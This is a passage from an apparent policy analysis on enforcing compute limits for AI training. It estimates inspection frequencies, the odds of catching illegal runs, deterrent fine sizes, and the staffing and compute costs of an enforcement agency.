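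Inspectors who visit a data centre four times a year have a reasonable chance of finding an illegal run. If the visits fall on random days, the chance that at least one happens during a 100-day run is 72%. If inspectors recognise an illegal run only half the time, their chance of catching it while it is under way falls to about 45%. With one visit a year and the same recognition rate, it would be only 14%. Better detection also makes smaller fines sufficient. At 45%, a fine above about $4.5 billion, instead of $8 billion, would deter the company that expected to gain $2 billion.

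The US enforcement unit costs about $410,000 per position, so 250 people would cost roughly $100 million a year. If 100 of them were specialists who each cost another $300,000, that would add $30 million. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, to re-run samples of companies' work, would add about $18 million. The total is about $150 million a year, slightly more than the cost of renting chips for a single run of 10^26 operations. A levy of $15 million on each developer would pay for it.

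The estimate depends most on the number of sites. As training becomes more efficient, smaller clusters will matter, and the country might have to monitor 500 data centres instead of 50. If the agency visited each one four times a year, it would need 400 data centre inspectors and about 700 staff in all. With one visit a year it would need about 325 staff, but most training runs at those sites would start and finish between visits.
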